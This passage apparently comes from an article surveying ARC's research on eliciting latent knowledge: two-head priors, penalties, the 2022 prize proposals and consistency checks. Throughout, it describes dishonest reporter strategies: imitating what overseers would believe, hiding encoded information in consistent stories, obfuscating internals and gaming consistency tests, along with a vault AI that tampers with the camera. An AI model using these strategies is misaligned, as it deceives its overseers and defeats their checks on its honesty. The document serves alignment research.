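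This only works if, as the savings from agreement shrink, the intended head gets shorter by the same amount. Hubinger had not established that, and called the idea a place to start. The procedure would also have to ensure in each round that the model can still be completed, which could be extremely hard to test in a neural network.

### Conditioning on the dataset

A check can also refer to the training footage. Suppose each clip has an earlier and a later part, and that a good world model can predict the later part from the earlier one. For the human simulator, the whole world model can then be left to the second stage, with a check that it predicts the later part of every clip in the dataset. The procedure redraws the world model until it passes, so what the model has learned about the world is never counted toward its complexity.

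Suppose the check takes 500 bits and determines almost all of the trillion-bit world model. With Christiano's figures for the heads, the simulator then takes about 1,500 bits in total, while a model that uses the same check but answers with the intended head takes 10,500. The simulator is still 9,000 bits shorter, as it was without the two stages. Adding the agreement condition would not help, because a world model that predicts all the footage already describes how people talk.

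Hubinger thought this was probably the most damaging objection to Christiano's version. The objection holds because the agreement condition applies to the questions and footage in the dataset, so the prior from which parameters are drawn already depends on the data.

### Requiring agreement on every possible input

The repair is to take the dataset out of the prior. Let $X$ be all possible inputs, $Q$ all possible questions and $f_?$ the check head. The two stages become

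$$\theta_1 \sim p(\theta_1), \qquad \theta_2 \sim p(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1) \;\text{ subject to }\; f_?(x,q) = \text{true for all } x \in X,\ q \in Q$$

Training uses the data only afterwards, to find the parameters that fit them. Nobody can run a check on every possible input, so Hubinger would train a second, adversarial network to search for inputs on which the check fails. This setup resembles a GAN.

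The honest pair can't pass if its heads have to agree everywhere. When the recording plays in the vault, the intended answerer should say "gone" and a correct model of the owner says "present". A reader raised a similar difficulty with a German phrase. If the questioner doesn't know German, would the model have to say that it doesn't know what the phrase means? Hubinger's check avoids this by making an exception. The heads must agree unless the question is one that the person can't be expected to understand and answer correctly. Writing $U$ for the test of whether she should understand, the check is

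$$f_?(x,q) = \big[f^+(x,q) = f^-(x,q)\big] \;\text{or}\; \text{not } U(x,q)$$

The attacker can still try to bring the dataset back in by giving the simulator a check that requires correct predictions only on inputs that look real and accepts anything on the rest. But to recognise which footage could really occur, the check would need a description of how the world behaves, which is what the world model is meant to provide. A general test for real inputs might therefore take nearly as many bits as the world model, leaving little or nothing to gain. Hubinger considered this a fairly good defence, as long as no short test picks out some useful part of the real data.

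Digital signatures could provide one. The holder of a private key can sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but can't produce new ones. Suppose the dataset includes a public key and many documents that someone signed with the matching private key. The simulator's check can require the world model to complete any document by adding a valid signature, and accept everything else. The check only has to contain the public key and the method for verifying signatures.

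Whether this attack works depends on the adversary. A perfect adversary could forge a signature on any string, including gibberish, so a valid signature would no longer mark real documents, and Hubinger concludes that the check would save no complexity. An adversary that has the dataset but can't forge signatures brings back the composition problem. It would test only the real signed documents, and to pass, the world model would have to predict how their authors write, so the check would supply much of the language whose complexity the honest pair needs agreement to offset.

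Keeping the dataset from the adversary solves this, because the adversary then can't produce any signed documents and the check again saves nothing. But the adversary would have to learn to find failures in the check without ever seeing the training data, which Hubinger thought might make the prior practically impossible to implement.

### What people should understand

The version without a dataset relies on the test $U$, which takes bits to specify. The honest pair was only level with the simulator before, so $U$ must add few bits for the pair to remain about as probable. If $U$ takes 200 bits more than the pair saves, the pair becomes $2^{200}$ times less probable than the simulator.

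The test has to identify questions that people should get right, including ones that an inaccurate human model gets wrong. The simplest test would be whether the person's answer matches the intended one, but then $U$ is true exactly when the heads agree, and the check reduces to "the heads agree, or they don't". Every human model passes this check, so it saves no complexity.

Restricting the check to real situations wouldn't work either. The defence against conditioning on the dataset assumes that a test for real inputs takes an enormous number of bits, and those bits would add to the honest pair's complexity. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution to this understandability problem, but he considered it the problem most likely to go away without a change to the prior, because it seemed to him that a simple version of the test should exist.

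### Human models that avoid difficult events

Another attack keeps the honest pair's first stage and changes only the human model. Agreement on all inputs requires the human model to give sensible answers in every situation the world model can produce, including some very strange ones. Describing people who never get into those situations may take fewer bits.

Hubinger's example is someone who lives for a million years. Such a person's behavior would be complicated, and no dataset contains an example of it. A small change to the human model could ensure that nobody chooses to live that long, and the model could then leave out how such people behave. It would still fit the training data but be wrong about a choice that real people might make. Christiano's original version probably has this problem too, but to a lesser extent, since its heads only have to agree on the collected questions.

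Making people avoid the event takes $m$ bits, and describing how they would behave if it happened takes $e$ bits. The attack succeeds when $e > m$. Christiano meant his stop-gradient to prevent this kind of simplification, but he knew of no equivalent for a procedure that draws programs at random.

Hubinger found one. It adds a guard head, which outputs true on questions that people should understand, and it draws the human model twice.

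1. Draw the first stage from the simplicity prior.
2. Draw a human model $h$ uniformly from all possible ones, without favouring simple ones.
3. Draw another human model $h'$ from the simplicity prior. Redraw it until the simulator head, using $h'$, gives the same answers as the intended head, using $h$, wherever the guard head requires agreement.
4. If $h$ and $h'$ are different, draw both again.

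The intended head answers questions about a world that contains $h$, so $h$ serves as the quantity that a stop-gradient would hold fixed. Changing $h'$ affects what the simulated person says but not the events she has to describe. A human model therefore no longer makes agreement easier by avoiding events.

Hubinger calculated that the attack now works only if $e > 2m$. Suppose avoiding an event takes 20 bits. If describing people's behaviour in that event takes 30 bits, the attack would have worked before but now fails. If it takes 500 bits, the attack still works. Hubinger suspected that repeating the procedure could raise the factor of two as high as necessary, but he hadn't done the analysis.

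He also thought the second step was probably impossible in a neural network. Choosing the weights uniformly at random would not choose the human models uniformly, because far more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. He hoped an ordinary stop-gradient would have the same effect as his procedure, but had no strong justification for this.

### Humans who understand nothing

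The exception for questions that people can't understand creates another problem, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". The test $U$ depends on the human model. If the second stage draws a person who understands nothing, $U$ is false for every question, so the heads never have to agree and the check passes on every input.

Such a human model can't fit data about real people, so training won't select it, but it makes the check easy to pass. The check saves many bits only if few random human models pass, and people who understand nothing may be very simple to describe. If describing one of them takes 50 bits, at least a share $2^{-50}$ of all draws pass, so the check can save at most 50 bits. The honest pair needs it to save about 10,000. With Christiano's figures, the pair would take at least $N + 10{,}950$ bits, even if $U$ itself took none, and the simulator would take $N + 1{,}000$.

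In the 64-model example, suppose 32 of the 60 human models that failed the agreement test describe people who understand nothing. With the exception in place, 36 models pass instead of 4. The honest pair's final probability falls from $2^{-8}$ to

$$\frac{2^{-12}}{36/64} \approx 2^{-11.2}$$

which is one ninth of the simulator's.

This argument is also better supported than some of the others, because it relies only on the fact that the saving can't exceed the length of the shortest passing second stage, not on the estimate that the two are equal.

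In a footnote, Hubinger describes a related human model that does fit the data. The honest pair answers the training questions with its intended head, so its human model only has to be accurate on questions about people and can otherwise describe someone who understands nothing. This saves all the bits needed to specify people's general beliefs about the world, such as what the vault's owner thinks about diamonds.

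Hubinger considered the "rocks for brains" problem basically fatal to the version without a dataset, just as conditioning on the dataset was basically fatal to Christiano's version. The stop-gradient procedure can work with or without a dataset, so developers who use it still have to choose which of the two problems to face.

His proposed solution was to stop consulting the human model about what people understand. The check could instead require agreement on a large set of questions about "basic" facts, if a short rule can pick them out without referring to people. He thought such a rule didn't seem that hard to find.

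Choosing the questions on which to require agreement may be harder than it sounds. The owner is wrong about even the seemingly basic fact of whether the diamond is in the vault when the recording plays. A correct model of the owner therefore fails any check that requires agreement on that question for every possible input. The rule for choosing questions must select by situation as well as topic, and exclude every situation in which something fools people. It must do this in the predictor's own terms, which may not include anything like "diamond" or "recording", and still leave enough questions to recover nearly all of the 10,000 bits.

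### Questions with more than one honest answer

All these calculations assume that each question has one honest answer. The commenter who gave the example of advice on designing a chair thought that open questions posed a particular problem for the agreement condition.

If the heads must agree on open questions, the intended head has to choose the same answer as the human from a huge number of honest answers. The commenter thought this would require something equivalent to predicting the human. In that case, the intended head would contain much of what it was supposed to replace, and it would be hard to say in which later cases the two heads should differ.

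Restricting the data to closed questions avoids this but may leave the model too little to learn from. Christiano's second step assumes that a small dataset of reliably correct answers is enough to recover the whole intended answerer. The commenter found it plausible that such data could teach a model how to put a given fact into words, but not how to choose among all the facts it has deduced. Physical laws constrain facts so tightly that a model can generalise well from a few examples, but the commenter doubted that what people value is similarly constrained.

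Christiano replied that he would relax the condition so that the intended head would only have to give answers that the simulated human finds plausible. This seems right for open questions, but it reduces the savings. If the relaxed condition lets 16 of the 64 human models pass instead of 4, the honest pair's final probability is $2^{-10}$, a quarter of the simulator's.

The commenter objected to Christiano's idea of settling open questions by debate, because a model would have to judge the debate and might learn to predict human judgments instead of judging honestly. Hubinger was more hopeful. He thought that if developers could be confident that training on closed questions had produced the intended answerer, they could rely on it to generalise to questions unlike any in the dataset, though he said that reaching that confidence was the hard part.

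The commenter also asked what the honest answer is when a person's own state affects the answer she gives. Nobody wants the answer Alice gives under blackmail, but it is less clear whether the model should correct for her being mildly anxious, unusually optimistic or slightly distracted. Christiano accepted that there were many problems of this kind, but thought other problems were more urgent because they were very likely to make the whole family of approaches fail.

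### Work on the prior since 2021

Scherlis proposed small image-recognition experiments in January 2022, but no published experiment appears to have tested the two-head prior since then. No published repair appears to address all of Hubinger's attacks either. It therefore remains unknown whether gradient descent would find the simpler unintended models Hubinger describes, or whether it would find the honest pair if those models didn't exist.

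Later in 2021, ARC examined several other ways to make training favour honest answers and argued that these were also insufficient. Most of them applied to a reporter that reads a finished predictor.

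## Translating the predictor's state directly (2021 to 2022, and what followed)

Christiano designed the two-head proposal to counter a human simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people. He soon described a case the proposal didn't seem to cover, in which the reporter itself learns how people interpret what they see. Training on human answers can then still produce a human simulator, even if the predictor doesn't model people at all.

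The case depends on the ontology mismatch between the human's world model, $(S, P, \Omega, O)$, and the predictor's, $(S', P', \Omega, O')$, which share only the possible observations $\Omega$. The intended answerer uses the correspondence $c$, which goes straight from $S'$ to $S$. The human simulator takes a detour through the footage:

$$c^*(s') = P\big(s \mid O(s) = O'(s')\big)$$

The result is a probability distribution over human trajectories, because many histories can look the same on camera.

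Specifying $c$ might take a great many bits, and forecasting footage doesn't require $c$. The detour uses only $P$, $O$ and $O'$, and the predictor already has $O'$. Christiano considered whether $c$ could save enough bits elsewhere to offset the bits needed to specify it, as the intended head was supposed to. Given the predictor's model, $c$ nearly determines the human's model, so a reporter that contains $c$ could save bits on $P$ and $O$. But people may have found their world model by looking for a simple one that predicts everyday observations. If so, a simplicity prior already describes their model in few bits, and including $c$ may save nothing. Christiano didn't consider this argument solid, but he thought the mismatch might need new ideas.

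Even a correct $c$ loses information. If the predictor tracks bacteria and the human has never heard of them, the most $c$ can convey is that Alice is sick. Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem but later decided it was probably tolerable, because events that people can't understand matter only when they have effects they can understand.

### A world made of cells

Mark Xu spent a week working with Christiano on an example simple enough to program, and described it in *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

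In Xu's example the grid is the whole world. People see a section $10^{10}$ cells wide and equally high, but only as a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Each pixel gives the number of live cells in a square of $10^{14}$ cells, and a new picture arrives every $10^8$ steps. From these counts, people have worked out a rough physics of three things:

- still life, which doesn't change;
- soup, which churns unpredictably, can grow, shrink or settle into still life, and sometimes emits gliders;
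- gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally and turn any still life they hit into soup.

The predictor has learned the actual cells and the actual rules. The intended answerer decides whether a region is soup by checking what the region's cells are doing. The human simulator adds up the cells and reports what people would infer from the counts. The two usually agree, because the count in a patch of soup goes up and down. They disagree when a soup regulates itself to keep its count constant, because the human simulator reports it as still life.

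Xu also gives an example of why this could matter. People send a glider across the board to find out whether a region is empty, and they build thick walls of still life to protect the glider. An adversary could turn part of a wall into self-regulating soup, get through and deflect the glider. Every picture would still show the walls intact.

One way to train $c$ would be to require the two models to stay in step. Let $T$ be one step forward in the human's model and $T'$ one step forward in the predictor's. A good translation should satisfy

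$$T(c(s')) = c(T'(s'))$$

so that translating and then moving forward gives the same result as moving forward and then translating. But a map that sends every board to the empty grid satisfies this perfectly, because an empty grid stays empty. Less extreme maps can exploit the fact that the human rules are more precise for gliders than for soup, and describe events in terms of gliders whether or not any are there.

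People also can't safely reject a translation just because it seems improbable. Some patterns, called glider guns, emit gliders indefinitely. The people in Xu's world mistake glider guns for soup, so they consider it very unlikely that one patch would emit a billion gliders, even when that is the honest answer.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues organise their report as a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train a reporter, and a breaker, who looks for cases where those methods fail.

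1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible predictor and a possible human.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

A single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, defeats a strategy. The standard is strict because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to find another. But the breaker wins only if the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and the model's internal state contains the correct one.

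In the main test case, the predictor is a Bayes net, a graph of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which. To make a forecast, it fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the actions, then computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, including the later footage. The human has a different Bayes net. The intended answerer computes each of the human's variables from the predictor's variables. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions, and infers her other variables from those.

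A real network is unlikely to be a single tidy Bayes net, though parts of it might work like one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, but they see no reason why a messier predictor would be easier to question.

The builder first tried to get better labels. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool another person who is watching, and then labels the footage herself. If the camera has a hundred software weaknesses, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploit number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A simulator of the observer would get this label wrong, while the intended answerer would get it right.

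The breaker replies with a reporter that makes the best inferences it can within the human's Bayes net. This reporter checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9, so it fits the operator's labels too. It fails only when the vault's AI system exploits something that no human model includes, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

Better labels didn't solve the problem, so the builder turned to penalties. Training minimises the loss on the questions plus a penalty that depends on how the reporter works. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the penalty determines which one training favours.

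### Penalties on complexity and computation time

A penalty on complexity might favor the intended answerer, because it needs only a way to find each concept in the predictor, while the human simulator contains a whole human world model. A developer could go further and train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The intended answerer would then need to find only a few concepts, but the human simulator may still need the entire human world model.

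But the human model has a fixed size, while the predictor can grow. If the predictor represents the vault as rigid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents the vault as molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer can make the translation longer, until it is longer than the human model.

An appendix to the report works this out in the Game of Life, with people who know objects only by their size and movement. The intended answerer has to contain each object's exact pattern of cells. The length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the length of the human rules grows more slowly. As an invented example, an irregular pattern of a million cells might take a million bits to describe, while the rule that an object of size 1,000,000 moves two squares per step takes a few dozen.

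The builder can instead penalise computation time. The human simulator has to work out an explanation of the whole video even to answer one simple question, while the intended answerer can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. This advantage may grow as the predictor grows.

Larger predictors also make translation slower. With $10^{13}$ variables, even a small computation on each one adds up. The human simulator is slower only if the training questions require difficult inferences, and it's hard to find difficult questions that still favour honesty. An encrypted message would be very hard for the human simulator to decode, but the predictor probably couldn't decode it either, so the intended answerer would have no advantage. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a clever dataset might still give the intended answerer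 a large enough advantage.

### Penalties for reading the predictor's late results

The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that needs the finished footage looks suspicious. The builder can penalise a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. In a version for neural networks, the reporter receives only the random numbers from which the predictor's state was sampled, so it has to recompute anything else it uses.

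Suppose that in a predicted minute, a thief puts up a fake screen and removes the diamond at second 20, and the screen rips at second 50. If the predictor works through the minute in order, the intended answerer can answer "gone" once the predictor reaches second 20. The human simulator needs the prediction up to second 50, because its answer depends on whether the owner will notice.

Now suppose a thief replaces the live picture with a recording at second 10, and will take the diamond at second 30 only if nobody can detect it. At second 10, it's unclear whether he will take the diamond, but it's clear that the owner will see it on the screen. A reporter can save time by answering "present" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be there or the owner will believe it is. This shortcut never gives a wrong answer on the training data, where the owner's beliefs are correct. Here it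 answers "present" at second 10, although an honest answer isn't available until second 30.

This reporter is only partly a human simulator. When the owner's beliefs are still uncertain, it may need to determine where the diamond really is, so it contains the translation as one of its components. Christiano and colleagues saw some hope in this and suggested using imitative generalization to have people learn the components in a usable form, then answering with the translation alone. They thought this had less than an even chance of working.

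### Counting the reporter's bits twice

A translation works only with the predictor it translates. The intended answerer might decide whether a diamond is present by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal. In a predictor where those variables represented something else, its answers would be gibberish. The human simulator reads only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter based on the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

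This extends the two-head idea from the human model to the whole predictor. In the two-head proposal, the intended head's rules for language help to specify how people talk. Here, knowing how each human concept appears in the predictor helps to specify the predictor. If a random predictor works with reporter $r$ with probability $2^{-s(r)}$, the total is

$$C(r) + C(\text{predictor}) - s(r)$$

bits. The neural network version uses squared parameter sizes instead of bits. A second optimisation searches for the simplest predictor that is consistent with the reporter, and the penalty counts only the real predictor's complexity beyond that.

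Consistency has to mean more than plausible answers. A very simple predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens could give plausible answers with many reporters, so the search would find it every time. A stricter test could also check conditional probabilities, such as how often alarms go off when there is a break-in.

The breaker's reply resembles Hubinger's attacks on the two-head proposal. A human simulator could contain a description of the predictor, check that the real one matches it, and give nonsensical answers if it doesn't. It would need only one random spot check per question. This reporter would work with only one predictor, so it would get the maximum credit.

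The comparison below uses a predictor of $N$ bits and Christiano's figures of 1,000 bits for the human simulator and 10,000 for the intended answerer.

| Reporter | Bits for the reporter | Credit $s(r)$ | Total with the predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | About 0 | $N + 1{,}000$ |
| Human simulator with a check | About $N + 1{,}000$ | $N$ | About $N + 1{,}000$ |
| Intended answerer | 10,000 | $s$, at most $N$ | $N + 10{,}000 - s$ |

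The check adds as many bits as it saves, so it gives the simulator no advantage in complexity. The intended answerer does better than both simulators if $s$ is over 9,000. That might be possible with a trillion-bit predictor, but not with a 2,000-bit one, because the real predictor is among those that work and so $s$ can't exceed $N$. With the 2,000-bit predictor, the intended answerer would take at least 10,000 bits in total, compared with 3,000 for a simulator.

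A predictor can be simple to describe but require enormous computation to run. For example, a low-level model of physics might contain a vast number of atoms that all follow the same few laws. Translating from it could be both long and slow, in which case penalizing complexity and computation time would also fail.

One objection is that a predictor of the real world also needs to describe its starting conditions, which include people and everything they know. That takes many bits, so no such predictor would be simple. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work, because the human simulator also describes how people answer and so can offset the bits for that part of the world just as well. They did not consider the question fully settled.

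They also suggested shortening the translation itself. A reporter might state only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, and training would search for whatever in the predictor fits that description. This could take far fewer bits than a complete definition. But it is hard to rule out the human simulator, which finds things that fit every fact people believe about diamonds.

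### The 2022 prizes

ARC offered prizes for new proposals in January and February 2022 and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000, a total of \$274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle every counterexample that ARC had listed so far. ARC then gave new counterexamples to the winning groups of proposals.

Several entrants suggested, as mentioned earlier, rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. But a reporter can earn this reward by working out the owner's probabilities and using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the possible answers. Suppose the picture is blurred and the owner would think there is a 30% chance that the diamond is gone. The reporter answers "gone" in about 30% of such cases, and its choice in each case might depend on numbers that represent the colour of the carpet. When the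 owner is certain, as she is in training, the reporter gives the same answer she would.

Other proposals required the reporter's answers to be useful to another AI system. In the most common version, a second model uses the answers to infer the predictor's internal state. Random answers should not help it much, especially if it lacks the computing power to reconstruct how the reporter generated them.

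A reporter can convey useful information without answering honestly, though. It could encode the predictor's state in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions where people don't know the truth. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions and the honest answer to each is "no" 95% of the time. Honest answers then carry about 5.7 bits in total, while answers used as an arbitrary code can carry 20. ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals with this weakness.

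The prize-winning versions restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that hides its code in a consistent story, using details that the footage doesn't settle. When tampering is possible, there are many such details, including whether tampering happened. Hiding a code this way may not be computationally practical in general, but ARC expected that it could be in some cases.

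A related group of proposals penalised reporters that help a second model predict human behaviour. If the reporter contains a human model, the second model should be able to use it. However, software can be obfuscated so that it still runs but nobody can extract its parts. If the human simulator is much simpler than the intended answerer, an obfuscated version may still be simpler, and it would avoid the penalty.

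#### Hiding what the owner will see

Some entrants tried to limit how many of the predictor's variables the reporter can read, since a reporter that sees only a few might be unable to reconstruct the footage. But the best variables to read can differ from case to case. A predictor might list statements about the world in the order it works them out, with no fixed place for the diamond. The reporter then has to choose which variables to read, and sometimes it can predict what the owner will believe from fewer variables than it needs to find the diamond.

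Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among those who proposed compressing the predictor's state before giving it to the reporter. Another network would produce a summary $Z$ with enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. A reporter that received only $Z$ would struggle to work out what a person would see.

The weakness is that the compressor can simulate the human itself. It can work out what the owner would conclude and encode only the answers to the chosen questions, as briefly as possible. This can give a shorter $Z$ than honest translation would, because it also discards everything that means nothing to her. It isn't clear that a real network could do this, since the obvious way to build the optimal code is to list every possible world. ARC expected the best practical compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people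 in others.

#### Small changes and gradual training

Sam Marks's proposal relied on continuity. Developers could penalise answers that change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. In a series of thefts, for example, the fake screen might take one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The last two thefts are nearly identical, and the intended answerer reports nearly the same events for both. The human simulator reports a theft on the ninth attempt and none on the tenth.

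This works only if similar internal states represent similar events. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" changes the state slightly but reverses its meaning, so the honest answer has to change sharply too. Requiring a smoother representation may not help, because small differences in the world can grow. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later.

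Abram Demski proposed testing answers by intervention. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer about the diamond from "present" to "gone", rerun the later computation, and ask people whether the new answers make sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed part of the state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person answering as usual. If someone has altered it, the reporter simulates a person answering on the assumption that the diamond is gone. Altering this part can be the smallest change that switches the answer, so the test would select it.

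Three other prize-winning entries started with a weak predictor and made it stronger in small steps. Honest translation may be the simplest policy for a reporter when the predictor is weak, and the reporter would then need only a small update at each step. Many machine learning researchers similarly think that a system trained early to be honest will stay honest, because switching to dishonesty takes a larger change.

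The argument may fail if the predictor develops a different way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking gliders and then add a model of individual cells, which at first has little influence on its forecasts. The reporter needs a complete new translation for the cells as soon as that model has any influence. Adding a human simulator for the cell model may take fewer bits. The reporter would then answer honestly or not depending on which representation the predictor used.

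### Comparing the reasons behind a prediction

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution existed at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues wrote that if they suddenly had to use a powerful system, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm people wouldn't raise is more likely to be drawing on the predictor's knowledge. This reasoning would fail if the reporters were trained to raise alarms or to disagree with one another.

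The approach that excited them most, though they admitted it was vague, was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. The owner expects that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. The intended answerer might match this expectation because two neurons in the predictor, one for each time, are strongly connected. The human simulator matches it because it searches for a story the owner would find coherent. Both sets of answers look equally sensible, but only the intended answerer's consistency comes from the predictor's model of the diamond.

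Training could therefore search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and favour reasons that are short or depend on the predictor. Developers could also compare how likely such a reason would be if the reporter had matched the two world models correctly with how likely it would be for a random reporter. But they would need to define a reason. Running the whole system on many examples and finding it consistent also counts as a reason, but it doesn't distinguish the two reporters.

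ARC later turned to comparing the mechanisms behind predictions without translating them, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The report already contains much of the motivation. If a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, the usual explanation is that nobody touched it. If somebody has swapped it for a replica, it looks the same because the replica is good. Christiano and colleagues only need to detect that the usual explanation is wrong, without working out how the swap happened.

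For the vault, developers could collect cases where the diamond is certainly safe and find what explains the predictor's forecast that the camera will show it. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast under a new plan. In the safe cases, the forecast depends on light from the diamond reaching the lens. If the new plan involves playing a recording, the forecast depends on a stored file instead, so the explanation differs and the owner can reject the plan. Developers would not need to find the predictor's internal representation of the diamond to do this.

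The method still has to decide which differences matter. A new lamp over the pedestal also changes why the camera shows a diamond, so an owner who rejected every unfamiliar explanation would reject many good plans. But an explanation as loose as "the camera sends a picture of a diamond" would also cover the recording.

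## Testing whether the answers fit together (2021 onwards)

True answers never contradict one another. If the diamond is in the vault, for example, it can't also be in a robber's pack. True answers also fit whatever people observe later. Developers can therefore train or reject a question-answering policy based on how well its answers fit together, without knowing the correct answer to any question.

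The simplest checks come from probability theory. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" should sum to one, and the chain rule should hold, so that $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$. Suppose a reporter gives a 99% probability that the real diamond is on the pedestal and a 40% probability that a fake is there instead. The two claims can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%. They add up to 139%, so we can tell without opening the vault that at least one of the probabilities is wrong.

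These checks apply to the answers. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes an attack in which a human simulator instead gains by checking the world model for contradictions.

### Coherent answers from misleading footage

A person who reasons well from misleading footage is also coherent. The table applies the chain rule to the vault example, with the same invented numbers as before. Each column shows the beliefs behind one policy before anyone looks at the screen.

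| | Intended answerer | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond is gone and the screen shows it | 96.03% | 0.001% |
| The diamond is present and the screen shows it | 3% | 99% |
| The screen shows a diamond | 99.03% | 99.001% |
| The diamond is gone, given that the screen shows it | 97% | 0.001% |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to the third, and the third multiplied by the fourth gives the first (apart from rounding). The first-row values differ by a factor of about 96,000, but the checks only compare numbers within a column, so both policies pass.

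A policy that has to answer "yes" or "no" can pass too, by choosing one complete story that the owner would consider possible and answering every question from that story. The reporter with the hidden code did this in ARC's counterexample.

### Comparing answers about many plans

Christiano and colleagues hoped to detect the human simulator by comparing its answers on different inputs. The simulator treats each clip separately and gives the answers a person would find most convincing, so its answers might be sensible for each clip but still form a strange pattern overall.

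In their example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in memory. This can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step towards taking over the camera, though it looks harmless. Among plans with this feature, the predictor's forecast is camera tampering in 49% and a successful defence in 1%, so the screen should show a diamond in about 50%. The owner can see that a plan has the feature but doesn't know its effect. She expects tampering in 1% of these plans and a successful defence in 1%, so she expects to see a diamond in about 2%.

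The human simulator interprets the predictor's footage as the owner would. The screen shows a diamond for half of the plans, and each time the owner considers tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations. The simulator therefore reports tampering for about 25% of all plans and a successful defence for about another 25%. It almost never reports both for the same plan, because either one is enough to explain the diamond.

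| | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended answerer | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

The simulator's answers still sum to one and obey the chain rule. But they imply that tampering and a successful defence tend to exclude each other, and nothing in the owner's understanding of the vault explains why they should. Developers could run the reporter on many plans, use its answers to estimate the probabilities of such combinations, and penalise it when people find those probabilities implausible.

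The two events might not be independent, for example if the vault has the resources for only one. The simulator would still report a stronger negative relationship than the intended answerer whenever the predictor expects to see a diamond more often than the owner does. If the predictor expects to see one less often, the simulator distorts the relationship in the other direction. Developers therefore have to find out which way the owner is wrong before they know what to penalise.

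Christiano had noted earlier, in a comment on *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, that requiring some answers to be independent of each other might rule out the human simulator. He also described a policy that this requirement would not rule out. That policy reports whichever set of beliefs has the highest expected reward from the human judge. No other policy can have a higher expected reward, and he thought this one would be about as simple as the human simulator.

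### Playing the "look consistent game"

Christiano and colleagues worked out how a dishonest reporter could pass the test for strange relationships.

1. It works out what the owner would believe about the current plan.
2. It looks for pairs of events, such as tampering and a successful defence, that her beliefs would link suspiciously for plans of this kind.
3. It changes its answers to push each link in the opposite direction, while keeping them compatible with the footage.
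4. It repeats this for enough pairs to gain more from the consistency test than it loses by departing from the owner's answers.

This reporter can even score better than an honest one, because it can produce links opposite to those expected of a human simulator, while the honest one reports whatever relationship the predictor has found.

To know which way to push, the reporter has to find out where the owner's expectations are wrong. It could run the full predictor on many similar plans, but that might take more computation than honest translation. Using a model only slightly better than the owner's would take less. If her model has size $N$, the intermediate model might have size $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$. The reporter could then run the intermediate model thousands of times with less computation than one pass through the predictor.

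Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. People choose between consistent stories partly by preferring simple models that have worked in the past, and a check for contradictions doesn't include that preference. But the researchers call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give honest translation a large computational advantage.

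### When coherence is expensive to fake

The owner in the table applies Bayes' rule exactly, which is easy with only two facts. But 60 yes-or-no facts about a building have $2^{60}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{18}$, which is too many for any person to go through. Christiano and colleagues consider it implausible that exact inference in a human's model of the world is feasible, so a human simulator has to approximate it.

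Approximate reasoning usually leaves some contradictions. The owner might estimate the risk of a break-in by thinking about locks and the risk of a missing diamond by thinking about thieves, and never notice that the two estimates conflict. A simulator that copies her answers will reproduce this conflict. To remove it, the simulator has to reason more carefully than she does, which takes more computation, while the intended answerer can still reuse the predictor's inferences.

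Checks across inputs could make this harder for the simulator. If developers choose at random which clips to compare, the reporter has to answer about one clip without information about which others its answer must fit. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A judge with little computing power can check much harder claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one. Each witness has to give answers that fit the other's without knowing what the other was asked, and a false story that allows this is usually far too hard to work out. The hope is that answering honestly would take the least computation of any way to pass the checks.

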